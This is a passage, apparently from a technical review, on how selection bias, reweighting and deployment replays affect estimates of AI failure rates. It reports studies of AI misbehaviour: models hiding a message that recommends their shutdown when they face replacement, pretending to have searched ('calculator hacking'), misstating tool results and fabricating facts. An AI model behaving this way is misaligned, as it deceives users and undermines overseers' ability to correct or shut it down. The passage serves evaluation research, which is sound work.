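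The small number is a little misleading, though. Meng shows that the failure rate and the tested share together limit the values ρ can take, and in this case −0.001 is the most negative value possible, since no selection can contain fewer than zero failures. For rare failures it is easier to think about $k$, the chance that staff pick a failing conversation divided by the chance that they pick a passing one. The failure rate they should expect in the tests is

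$$\frac{kp}{kp+1-p}\approx kp.$$

If staff are half as likely to pick a failing conversation as a passing one, they will measure a failure rate of about 0.5% instead of 1%, however many tests they run. ρ is −0.0005 with 1,000 tests and −0.005 with 100,000, even though staff choose conversations in the same way. A developer who learns ρ from one round of testing therefore can't simply reuse it for a round of a different size. The 100,000 tests have an effective sample size of about 400, and so would a million.

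Meng's identity covers only inputs that belong to the population. The company's original 1,000 test inputs don't, because staff wrote them. One way to include them is to pair each written prompt with a different real conversation that it is supposed to represent. The total error is then Meng's expression for the paired conversations, plus the average difference in outcome between the written prompts and those conversations. The identity doesn't limit that difference. Treating it as small is a further linking assumption, and a doubtful one if staff write shorter and tidier messages than users do. Next month's conversations aren't in the log either, so a claim about them also requires use to stay much the same.

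### Over-selecting rejected responses

Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, deliberately created a selection effect using data for which they already knew the right answer. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people talked with language models and rated every response from 1 to 100. At each turn, a participant saw several responses and chose one to continue from. The chosen responses averaged 81.7 and the rejected ones 54.1.

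Kawano and colleagues treated all 68,371 ratings as the population and divided them into 63 groups, one for each combination of 21 models and three types of conversation. They then drew samples in which a chosen response was 0.54 times as likely to appear as a rejected one, and analysed them as if they were random. They repeated this 100 times at each sample size. When the sample was 5% of the population, the correlation between being sampled and the rating had a magnitude of 0.029. The resulting bias was similar to that of a typical online survey panel of volunteers.

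Larger samples didn't reduce the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true group averages much less than 95% of the time. The published sampling rates and average ratings imply that the estimates were a little under four points too low. With random samples, the typical error for a group was 2.5 points when the sample was 10% of the population and 1.7 points when it was 20%. By a rough calculation, a constant bias of nearly four points would reduce the coverage of a nominal 95% interval to about 70% at the smaller sample size and about 40% at the larger, because the interval gets narrower while the bias stays the same.

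Using a grading model to score the entire population doesn't solve the problem either. The standard method, prediction-powered inference, takes the model's average score over all responses and corrects it by the average gap between human and model scores in the human-labelled sample. If that sample over-represents rejected responses, the correction is wrong too. The grading model in this study captured little of the difference between chosen and rejected responses, scoring them about 5 points apart when participants rated them about 28 apart.

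Kawano and colleagues imposed the selection themselves and measured satisfaction, not compliance with a rule. Their experiment therefore demonstrates the mechanism but not how large the effect usually is in AI testing. This kind of selection is realistic, however, because in deployed systems, which conversations people grade often depends on a complaint, an automatic flag or a reviewer's attention. Kawano and colleagues add that nobody can check an assumption about the selection process from the labelled data alone, so they recommend probability samples.

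### How far safety prompts are from ordinary chat

If the test inputs are a public benchmark, a developer can at least compare them with real messages. Kaur did this for AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, using 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. On a measure based on shared words, the average similarity among benchmark prompts was 0.18, while their similarity to the chat queries was 0.057. A neural network that compares meanings gave 0.19 and 0.055. Benchmark prompts were thus more than three times as similar to each other as to ordinary chat. (A useful comparison would be how similar chat queries are to each other, which may also be low, since people ask chatbots about so many things.)

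On two other measures, which compare whole distributions, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the chat queries. Agreement between the two benchmarks would therefore be weak evidence about ordinary use.

The chat collection samples ordinary use, but real use also includes deliberate attacks, some in code, in other languages or framed as role-play. Kaur's measurements don't establish how far the benchmarks could be from traffic that includes these attacks. A set of harmful requests could be far from ordinary chat but close to what attackers send, as its designers presumably intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to compare the benchmarks with such traffic, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the benchmarks.

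You can't work out the error in a measured failure rate from how different the test prompts look from real ones. In Meng's identity, the error depends on how whether a prompt is selected relates to whether the system fails on it. Test prompts that look nothing like real ones still give the right rate if the system fails equally often on both. A test set can also closely resemble real prompts and give too low a rate because it leaves out the few that cause failures.

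### Bounds without assumptions

A developer who won't make any claim about the untested part of real use can still state a range, like the 0% to 5% for an assistant with no failures in the tested 95% of use. In general, if the failure rate is $r$ in a tested share $w$ of use and could be anything in the rest, then

$$wr\;\le\;R_P\;\le\;wr+(1-w).$$

The range is $1-w$ wide, and more testing of the part already covered doesn't narrow it. To show this way that the failure rate is at most one in a thousand, the tests would have to cover at least 99.9% of use, even if they found no failures.

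It is hard to decide what the tests cover. If they cover only the conversations tested, then 1,000 conversations cover 0.01% of a log of 10 million. Even if all 1,000 pass, the failure rate for the whole log could be anywhere from 0% to 99.99%.

Literal coverage is better when users keep sending the same inputs. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, reaches the same condition by studying how to evaluate a model that may have seen the test items during training. Such a model could have memorised the right answers to those items and be wrong about everything else. Talwar proves that, without fresh inputs, accurate evaluation is possible only if a small set of inputs accounts for nearly all use. He calls a distribution amenable if, for each number $t$, some set of $t$ inputs covers all but a share $a_t$ of use, and $a_t$ approaches zero as $t$ grows. In the notation above, testing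 that set gives $w=1-a_t$.

In a collection of Reddit posts with 3.46 million distinct words, 1,000 words make up nearly three quarters of all occurrences, and 100,000 make up nearly 99%. Whole conversations repeat far less. Talwar cites a finding that over 30% of real ChatGPT prompts fall into one of 66 tasks, but two prompts for the same task are different inputs, so a developer who counts a whole task as covered has to assume that the system behaves similarly across it. Even with that assumption, tests of those 66 tasks might leave a range of possible compliance rates about 70 percentage points wide.

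### What narrower bounds assume

Narrower bounds rely on some limit to how different the tests and real use can be. The simplest is a number $B$ such that no input is more than $B$ times as common in use as in the tests. With $f(x)$ again standing for the probability of failure on input $x$,

$$R_P=\sum_x\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,Q(x)f(x)\;\le\;B\,R_Q.$$

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) rely on this kind of assumption in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Their method limits the chance that a deployed system will fail in a way testers haven't seen. To allow test tasks to come from a different distribution than real ones, they require the ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$ to be known and to stay below a fixed $B$.

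Ordinary requests make up 90% of the use of the company's assistant and 20% of the tests, a ratio of 4.5. The other two strata are more common in the tests than in use, so $B$ would be 4.5 if the staff's prompts of each kind were distributed like real ones of that kind. A failure rate of 1.2% in the tests would then mean a rate of at most 5.4% in use, before any allowance for sampling error. This bound is loose because it ignores which strata the failures came from, which weighting takes into account. If users send anything that the tests never include, $B$ is infinite and there is no bound.

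A developer who picks tests from logs can limit $k$ instead. Suppose 1,000 picked conversations all pass. If they were random, the upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 0.3%. If staff were at least a fifth as likely to pick any failing conversation as any passing one, the bound would rise to about 1.5%. The figure of one fifth needs justification. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) notes that researchers often set such limits ad hoc and can end up with bounds too loose to use.

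Their own method replaces the overall limit with a list of the variables that drive selection. They developed it for medical models that hospitals train on their own patients and want to use elsewhere. It assumes that, among people who are alike on the listed variables, selection is unrelated to the outcome. It also assumes that every kind of case in the wider population had some chance of being selected, and that the loss (the penalty for a bad prediction) is never negative. The developer needs complete data from the wider population on at least one of the variables, plus the means and variances of the others. The calculation matches the population on the variables with complete data and assumes the worst case for the rest.

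A simple version for the assistant shows how this narrows the range. Suppose staff choose conversations partly by the user's mood. They note the mood for each test, but nobody has recorded it for the whole log. The assistant fails in 0.2% of tests with calm users and 2% of tests with upset ones. If mood is the only thing that affects selection, the failure rate in use is an average of those two rates with unknown weights, so it can't be above 2% (again ignoring sampling error). Without any assumptions, the upper limit would be nearly 100%. But if staff also skipped conversations for some unlisted reason connected with failure, such as length, the rate in use could be above 2%.

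### When deployment picks the extremes

Even a random sample can mislead if it comes from the wrong stage of the process. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) studies searches for new materials, catalysts or machine-learning settings, in which a predictive model scores many candidates and researchers adopt the highest-scoring one. They typically check the model by testing a random sample of candidates and counting how many it overrates by more than some tolerance.

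Suppose a share $p$ of candidates is overrated. The chance that a pool of $N$ candidates contains at least one overrated candidate is $1-(1-p)^N$, which is about $Np$ when $Np$ is small. Overrated candidates tend to have high scores, and in the worst case one of them wins whenever the pool contains any. If $p$ is 0.1% and $N$ is 1,000, the winner could be overrated 63% of the time.

How close a real model comes to the worst case depends on where its errors fall. Ma and Zhao built two linear models in the same way to choose settings for a classifier. In random audits, the models overrated 24.7% and 25.2% of candidates. When each model picked the best of 1,000 candidates, one model's pick was overrated 0% of the time and the other's 100%. Some other types of model had audited error rates as high as 33% but rarely picked an overrated candidate from a large pool, so a random audit can also overstate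 the risk of a bad pick.

Some chat assistants, which Ma and Zhao didn't test, include a similar step. Suppose the company's assistant drafts 16 replies to each request and sends the one that a scoring model rates most helpful. If one draft in a thousand recommends a dose, and the scoring model always rates such drafts highest because they answer the question directly, then about 1.6% of the replies that users receive will break the rule. A user who rewords a request until the assistant complies is selecting replies in a similar way.

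The remedy is to sample the model's choices after it has made them. Ma and Zhao repeatedly draw a pool, let the model choose from it and check only its choice. About 300 checks without an error show with 95% confidence that the model makes a bad choice less than 1% of the time. For pools of 100, an audit of random candidates would have to show an error rate below one in 10,000 to guarantee the same thing, which takes about 30,000 checks without an error. The result applies only to the model and kind of candidates audited, so Ma and Zhao require a new audit after the model is retrained or the candidates change.

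## Can results be reweighted to describe real use?

The company's staff put 80% of their tests into medical requests, which make up 10% of real use. All 12 failures came from those tests, so the raw failure rate of 1.2% depends heavily on the share of medical tests the staff chose. The obvious correction is to weight each result by how common its kind of request is in real use, as pollsters do when too few young people respond.

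Whether reweighting works depends on how the test inputs were chosen. If a random number generator picked them with unequal but known probabilities, weighting removes the bias exactly, on average over repeated draws. If people picked them, weighting removes the bias only if some assumption about their choices is true.

### Known selection probabilities

Suppose a keyword filter flags one million of the 10 million logged conversations as possibly medical. A random number generator picks each flagged conversation with probability 1 in 2,000 and each of the others with probability 1 in 18,000, which gives about 500 of each. Each failure in the sample then counts as 2,000 failures in the log if the conversation was flagged, or 18,000 if it wasn't. If five flagged conversations fail and no others do, the estimated failure rate is 5 × 2,000 out of 10 million, or 0.1%.

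This is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which dates from 1952. With $Y_j$ again 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and $\pi_j$ for conversation $j$'s probability of selection, a sample $S$ from a log of $N$ conversations gives

$$\hat R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\in S}\frac{Y_j}{\pi_j}.$$

Conversation $j$ adds $Y_j/\pi_j$ to the sum with probability $\pi_j$ and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds $Y_j$, just as it would if the company tested the whole log. A crude filter makes the estimate noisier (a single unflagged failure would have raised it from 0.1% to 0.28%) but doesn't bias it. The method requires every conversation to have a known probability above zero of being drawn. If the company excluded long conversations from the draw, reweighting could not correct for their absence.

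The same correction works for inputs that a program generates, if someone can calculate how often it produces each one. The importance-weighted estimator multiplies each verdict $Y_i$ by the ratio of the input's frequency in use to its frequency in the tests:

$$\hat R_P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,Y_i.$$

Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, shows that the exact condition is that $Q(x)$ must be above zero wherever the product of $P(x)$ and the quantity being averaged is not zero. A tester could skip inputs on which the system never fails, but nobody knows in advance which those are. The safe rule is to give every input that users might send some chance of appearing in the tests.

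Kawano and colleagues could have corrected for over-sampling rejected chatbot responses in their experiment, because they knew the selection probabilities, but they deliberately left the weights out. They also mention that Pinterest, which knows its selection probabilities, uses a Horvitz-Thompson-type estimator to monitor its traffic for content that breaks its policies.

### Weighting hand-picked tests

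Prompts that staff wrote or picked by judgement have no $\pi_j$ to divide by. Nor can anyone work out $P(x)/Q(x)$ for a single free-text prompt, since most long prompts occur only once. Testers therefore usually weight whole strata. If stratum $h$ makes up a share $w_h$ of real use and the system failed $k_h$ of $n_h$ tests in it, the stratified estimate is

$$\hat R=\sum_h w_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}.$$

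For the company's assistant this is

$$0.9\times\frac{0}{200}+0.099\times\frac{7}{700}+0.001\times\frac{5}{100}=0.104\%,$$

less than a tenth of the raw rate. The open medical stratum contributes 0.099 percentage points of that and the disguised stratum only 0.005, despite its 5% failure rate.

The estimate requires tests in every stratum, and within each stratum the staff must have picked prompts without regard to whether the assistant would fail on them. Drawing prompts at random from the stratum's real requests would guarantee this second condition, but if the staff chose prompts any other way, the company has to assume that it holds.

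In *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) state a stronger version of the assumption, adapted from conventional software testing. Engineers who test a car's brakes divide speed into ranges and assume that a test at 3.1 km/h will have the same result as one at 4.9 km/h. For a machine-learning system, Wiesbrock and Großmann assume instead that every input in a stratum has the same *probability* of failure, and they advise testers to keep dividing strata until they believe this. If the assumption holds, it doesn't matter which inputs testers pick within a stratum. That is a strong assumption for a stratum such as "open medical requests", which includes questions about both aspirin and chemotherapy.

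They also show how much the mix of inputs can affect measured accuracy. They trained a network to recognise attributes of pedestrians, then selected test images in several ways. When every combination of attributes was equally likely, the measured accuracy was clearly different from the developer's figure of about 95.5%. Selecting each attribute at a realistic frequency brought it much closer, and modelling how attributes go together, as height does with age, brought it closer still. The images all came from the network's training data, so the experiment shows how well each selection method reproduces the developer's figure, not how well the network would perform on a real street.

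### How much the ordinary requests could hide

The textbook standard error for the weighted rate of 0.104% is 0.037 percentage points, which gives an interval from about 0.03% to 0.18%. This interval is far too narrow because the formula estimates each stratum's uncertainty from its observed failures. Since no ordinary request failed, the formula treats the ordinary failure rate as known to be zero.

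200 tests on ordinary requests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.49% on those requests. Ordinary requests are 90% of use, so they alone could contribute 0.9 × 1.49%, or 1.34%, to the overall failure rate. The company couldn't get an upper confidence bound below that even if it knew the assistant never failed on medical requests. The staff ran only a fifth of their tests on ordinary requests, which matter most for the overall rate.

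To include the medical strata, the company can compute a bound for each of the three strata at 98.3% confidence, so that the risks of error total 5%, then weight each bound by its stratum's share of use and add them. The table shows the results for four ways of dividing 1,000 tests, assuming that each stratum keeps its observed failure rate. The weighted estimate is 0.104% in every row.

| Ordinary tests | Open medical tests | Disguised medical tests | Failures in each | Overall upper bound |
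|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 700 | 100 | 0, 7, 5 | 2.05% |
| 480 | 500 | 20 | 0, 5, 1 | 1.03% |
| 780 | 200 | 20 | 0, 2, 1 | 0.88% |
| 880 | 100 | 20 | 0, 1, 1 | 1.03% |

Moving 580 tests to ordinary requests cuts the bound by more than half, but moving another 100 raises it again because the open medical rate becomes too uncertain.

The standard rule for dividing tests, Neyman allocation, minimises the variance of the weighted estimate. It makes the number of tests in each stratum proportional to

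$$w_h\sqrt{r_h(1-r_h)},$$

where $r_h$ is the stratum's failure rate. Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend it too, although their printed formula omits the square root. Applied naively to the company's results, it would assign no tests at all to ordinary requests, because their observed failure rate is zero. Wiesbrock and Großmann avoid this by never letting the assumed rate fall below $1/(n_h+1)$, here 1 in 201. The rule then gives 863 ordinary tests, 134 open medical and 3 disguised.

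The company would learn almost nothing about disguised requests from three tests. If it also wants to claim that no stratum has a high failure rate, it needs hundreds of tests in each, and these come out of the same budget as the tests for estimating the overall rate.

Stratifying also raises the upper bound, because adding the strata's separate bounds allows for bad luck in all of them at once. If the company instead drew 1,000 requests completely at random and saw one failure, about the number expected from the weighted estimate, its upper bound would be 0.47%, much lower than any in the table. The bound rises further with more strata. If the company split the 200 ordinary tests into ten equal strata of 20 and added their separate 95% bounds, ordinary requests would contribute 12.5% to the total bound instead of 1.34%, even with no failures.

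Better methods recover some of the lost precision. *Frequentist and Bayesian Coverage Estimations for Stratified Fault-Injection* compares several methods for a related problem, in which engineers deliberately introduce faults to measure how often a system's defences handle them. On two hypothetical systems, one Bayesian method gave valid limits that were much less conservative than the frequentist ones, but still more conservative than those from simple sampling.

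### Where the shares come from

The weights come from an operational profile, which lists the strata and each one's share of real use. The term comes from software engineering. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes how to build a profile and use it to direct development and testing towards the functions that people use most. In a telephone example from Musa (1999), 18% of operations are answered voice calls to a customer without a pager, 17% are unanswered ones and 15% are faxes.

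A telephone exchange can detect which calls are faxes, but an assistant's developer has to read a sample of logs, or have a model read them, to decide which stratum each request belongs to. In a random sample of 10,000 requests, about ten would be disguised medical requests, so their true share could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18% because of sampling error alone. This assumes that whoever sorts the requests recognises the disguised ones. Any they miss go into the ordinary stratum, where the company will weight them as if the assistant never failed on them. If a product has no logs, the developer has to build the profile from an earlier system's data or from outside sources. Wiesbrock and Großmann suggest starting with published statistics for each feature of the input and then modelling how the features depend on each other.

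An error in the shares changes the weighted rate by $\sum_h \Delta w_h\,r_h$, where $\Delta w_h$ is the error in each share. If 5% of use that the company counted as ordinary really consisted of disguised medical requests, the failure rate would be 0.35% instead of 0.104%. At least the error is proportional to the mistake. Software engineers have often used more elaborate models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. Chen, Mathur and Rego, in *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates*, tried four of these on randomly generated programs and found that errors in the estimates grew nonlinearly with errors in the profile. (A developer can also treat the shares as uncertain in a Bayesian model.)

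Even an accurate profile describes one group of users at one time. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than another. He thought that testing a program in one environment could not, at the time, predict its reliability in another.

Stratified results offer a partial way round this, since a developer can keep each stratum's failure rate and replace only the shares. If open medical requests doubled to 19.8% of use at the expense of ordinary ones, the company's estimate would rise to 0.203% without any new tests. Ehrenberger, in *Operating Experience of Programs and Changing Demand Profile*, proposes this for conventional software, treating each path of execution through a program as a stratum. His conditions are strict:

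- The software must be identical in the old and new settings.
- One run must not influence later ones.
- The inputs within each path must be distributed in much the same way as before.

Updating the model breaks the first of these conditions, and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations may break the second. The third would fail if a hospital adopted the assistant, because nurses don't ask the same medical questions as the general public. Ehrenberger thinks meeting all the conditions takes so much work that it is worthwhile only for safety applications.

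Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, calculated how the choice of tests affects the bound on a program's failure rate when use later changes. His toy program has a starting segment and two branches of equal length. If 99% of tests go down one branch and users then split evenly between the two, the bound becomes 17 times worse. If the tests split evenly and 99% of users then take one branch, the bound doesn't change. His calculation assumes that faults are equally likely in every line of code and cause failures in proportion to how often that code runs. Neither assumption applies directly to a language model.

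The same trade-off applies here, because dividing tests to suit present use gives an upper bound that is low now but sensitive to changes in use. If disguised medical requests grew to 10% of use, perhaps because a trick for getting doses spread online, the plan with 780 ordinary tests would give an upper bound of about 3.5%, compared with about 3.0% for the staff's original plan, which had a hundred disguised prompts.

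### Extreme weights

Unequal weights leave a test set with less information than its size suggests. Effective sample size measures this loss too, as it did for clustered prompts. Elvira (2018) explains it through a ratio of two variances, one for plain sampling and one for weighted sampling. If every outcome has the same variance, it equals

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

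where $w_i$ is now the weight of test $i$. In the company's tests, an ordinary result has a weight of 4.5 (90% of use divided by 20% of tests), an open medical result 0.14 and a disguised one 0.01. The 1,000 tests have an effective size of 246.

Reweighting can go much worse than this. Owen simulated a software project of ten tasks with random durations to estimate the probability that it would take more than 70 days. Such overruns were very rare, so he made every task four times as long on average and weighted the results to compensate. The 10,000 simulations had an effective sample size of only 4.9, and one of them carried 43% of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks on the project's critical path and ran 200,000 simulations. This worked well, giving a probability of about 3 in 100,000 with a standard error of about 1% of that estimate.

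The formula gives those 200,000 simulations an effective size of only 7,470, yet their variance was about 1,200 times lower than 200,000 unweighted simulations would have given. The formula uses only the weights, but Owen cautions that outcomes and weights are linked. Over-sampling is very efficient or wasteful depending on whether it concentrates on the inputs that cause failures.

A tester who isn't sure which inputs those are can use a defensive mixture, drawing a fixed share α of the tests from P and the rest from wherever they expect trouble. No weight can then exceed $1/\alpha$. If the company drew half of its 1,000 tests at random from real use and kept the staff's mix for the other half, about 550 would be ordinary requests and the largest weight would fall from 4.5 to about 1.6. Capping extreme weights also makes an estimate less variable, but it introduces bias. In this example,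 it would reduce the contribution of ordinary requests, which the staff had tested too little.

### Over-sampling misbehaviour on purpose

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute used skewed sampling in *Propensity Inference* to study what makes language models act in ways people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the model down. They put 23 models into 11 simulated workplaces and varied 12 features of each situation, collecting 628,653 samples.

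The researchers typically saw no misbehaviour in their first versions. They rewrote the workplaces until some appeared, and increased the frequency of conditions they expected to cause it. The model's goals conflicted with those of the people around it in 75% of samples, and it faced replacement in 50%. Only 15% included an instruction to avoid unwanted or misaligned actions. Misbehaviour occurred in 21% of all samples.

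Järviniemi and colleagues report how much each feature changes the odds of misbehaviour, which depends less than the 21% figure does on how often the feature appears in the data. The 21% is not an estimate of how often models misbehave at work, and they don't present it as one. Because they chose the features at random with published probabilities, someone with an operational profile could in principle reweight the samples to match that profile.

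Reweighting would greatly reduce the effective sample size. If goal conflicts occur in 1% of real situations, correcting for that one feature would cut it to about a quarter of the actual number. If six independent features each needed a correction of that size, the effective sample size would fall from 628,653 to about 170.

There is also no obvious profile to use. Järviniemi and colleagues write that no sampling distribution is canonical, because even a uniform one depends on which options the researchers chose to implement. One feature they vary is what the model is told about who can read its reasoning. In five of its eight versions, the reasoning is hidden from people. Choosing uniformly among the eight would hide the reasoning 62.5% of the time. Merging them into "hidden", "visible" and "not mentioned", then choosing uniformly among those three, would hide it a third of the time. In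 the study, it was hidden in 82% of samples. All three designs are reasonable, and each would give a different overall rate of misbehaviour.

Järviniemi and colleagues did use weights for another purpose. They had collected far more samples from some models and workplaces than from others, so they made each model count equally and gave less weight to workplaces that were variations on one scenario. They call this "somewhat unprincipled" but better than letting sample counts determine the result.

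They also describe a side effect of over-sampling that weights would not remove. While rewriting the workplaces, they learned the most about which changes worked in the most common conditions. The final versions may therefore be better at drawing out misbehaviour in those conditions than in rare ones, which would make the rare ones look safer than they are.

### What weighting cannot repair

A stratum with no tests has no measured failure rate to weight. A developer that knows the stratum is missing can at least allow for any rate from 0% to 100% there. Rescaling the other shares to add up to 100% means assuming that the missing requests fail as often as the rest. More often, nobody knows the stratum is missing. The profile has a category such as "ordinary" that takes in whatever the others leave out, so the shares add up to 100% and the table looks complete.

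Weights also can't correct for biased selection within a stratum. Suppose the staff who assembled the 700 open medical prompts were only a fifth as likely to keep a prompt the assistant failed as one it passed. The observed failure rate of 1% would then mean a true rate of 4.8%, and the overall rate would be about 0.48% instead of 0.104%. Reweighting would not correct this, because the stratum's weight depends only on its share of use, which is still 9.9%.

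If the staff chose prompts based on a characteristic they recorded, finer strata can help. Suppose half of the open medical prompts were about infants, and all seven failures were among them. The failure rate is then 2% for infants and zero for everyone else. If only a tenth of real open medical requests are about infants, the rate for the stratum falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the overall estimate falls from 0.104% to about 0.025%. The verdicts are the same in both calculations, and the estimate is lower because the staff recorded the patient's age.

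The company could keep dividing in this way, by drug, language or length of conversation, and each division might raise or lower the estimate. To know when to stop, it would have to run the assistant on some requests that users really sent, because the test results don't show where that point is.

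## How well do tests forecast failures in real use?

Before releasing a new version of an assistant, a developer can run it on requests that users sent to the previous version, treat the failure rates as a forecast, and compare them with the failure rates after release. OpenAI has done this for several of its GPT-5 models, which gives a rare direct check on how well tests predict failures in real use.

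### Replaying old conversations

Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation. They pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations and cut each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model writes the next reply. A grading model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or misstating what a tool returned, and the share of replies with each kind is the forecast. After release, the same grading model judges a sample of the new model's real replies.

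The study uses about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It leaves out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so neither the forecasts nor the outcomes cover that traffic. The same grader was used for both. If the grader wrongly flagged one good reply in 20,000, it would add 5 per 100,000 to both the forecast and the measured rate. That is a large part of several of the measured rates, and it would make the forecasts and outcomes agree more closely than the true rates do.

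Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two simpler forecasts. One uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. If the new model fails on more of them than the old one did, the forecast is that the behaviour will become more common. To forecast a rate, they fitted a line for each category between the logarithm of the failure rate on these prompts and the logarithm of the rate in use. Each line has only three points, one for each of three earlier models. The other forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one.

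The team registered its hypotheses, scoring rule and forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before any member looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts were blind to the results but not strictly made in advance. The team later found one mistake in the hard-prompt estimates and another in a copied rate. Both had favoured the replay, and the final figures correct them.

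### Direction and size of the changes

The replay was good at predicting the direction of large changes in how common a behaviour was. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which a category with hard prompts changed in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%), and the hard prompts did so in 7 (54%).

These numbers are small, and three of the hard prompts' six misses were ties. No earlier model had failed on any of the hard prompts about extremism, and GPT-5.4's failure rate on them was also 0.0%, so those prompts gave no direction of change. Without the ties, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release with blind forecasts. The replay got all four right and the hard prompts got two. For the 14 smaller changes, the replay was right 8 times and the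 hard prompts 9, which is about what guessing would give.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies. "Calculator hacking" means that the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. "Non-violent wrongdoing" means that it helps with illegal acts that involve no direct violence.

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Replay forecast | Hard-prompt forecast | GPT-5.4 in use |
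|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | none | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | none | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | none | 35.2 |

The replay forecast the failure rate in use more accurately than the hard prompts did in 6 of the 9 categories that have hard prompts. In the non-violent wrongdoing category, GPT-5.4's failure rate on the hard prompts fell from 7.7% to zero, which implied that the behaviour would almost disappear, but the rate in use hardly changed. The replay also beat the hard prompts on the registered score, which measures how probable each forecast made the observed counts (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmation, because they corrected the inputs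 after seeing the outcomes.

The replay did no better overall than assuming no change. Its forecast was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. This split makes the replay look a little better than it is, because "no change" is wrong by definition in the first group, and nobody knows before release which categories belong to it. The results still suggest that the method could be useful as a warning of large changes. The replay does better on direction partly because the direction forecast compares simulated rates for the old and new models, so any constant bias in the simulation cancels out.

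The replay failed to warn of a rise in calculator hacking. It forecast a fall to 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

### Changed traffic or an unfaithful test?

A replay can go wrong because users have started sending different things, or because the model behaves differently in the replay than it does in the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two after release by running GPT-5.4 again, this time on conversations that users had had with GPT-5.4 itself. Call the original forecast $A$, the rate in the second replay $B$, and the real rate $C$. Then

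$$\frac{C}{A}=\frac{B}{A}\times\frac{C}{B}.$$

Both replays use the same model and the same test environment, so $B/A$ reflects only the change in conversations. $C/B$ compares similar conversations in the replay and in the product, so it reflects only the change in environment. The two errors can partly cancel, for example when new traffic raises a rate and a flaw in the simulation lowers it.

The test environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched real use perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. In the notation used earlier, $Q$ was fairly close to $P$, but $f(x)$ was different in the test. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the test generated replies with software that differed from the production version, a problem they have since fixed. A deeper problem is that a model's tools depend on things outside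 the conversation, such as files and websites that have changed since it took place.

That difficulty is worst for agents that edit files and send network requests, because running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses instead. In an experiment with its employees' coding sessions, a model trying to tell real sessions from simulated ones mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

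Traffic also changes even when the model stays the same. For the median category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between models, although updates to the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) account for an unknown part of this. Williams and colleagues sampled from long periods and now think that sampling from the most recent weeks might have worked better.

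### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside auditors don't have ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Three GPT-5 models each wrote new final replies for 100,000 of these conversations.

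Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts picked the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is weak but useful, given that the conversations were years old and with much less capable models. Auditors are also limited because they usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deceptive and similar behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies', because its users were talking to OpenAI's models.

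### Extrapolating from near misses

A replay of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes forecasting such failures from prompts that the system handled well but could have failed on.

They start by estimating $f(x)$ for each test prompt, which they call its elicitation probability. A prompt that passes a hundred times in a row may still have a 0.1% chance of failing, while another has one in a billion. A list of passes hides this difference. They then convert each probability $p$ into a score,

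$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

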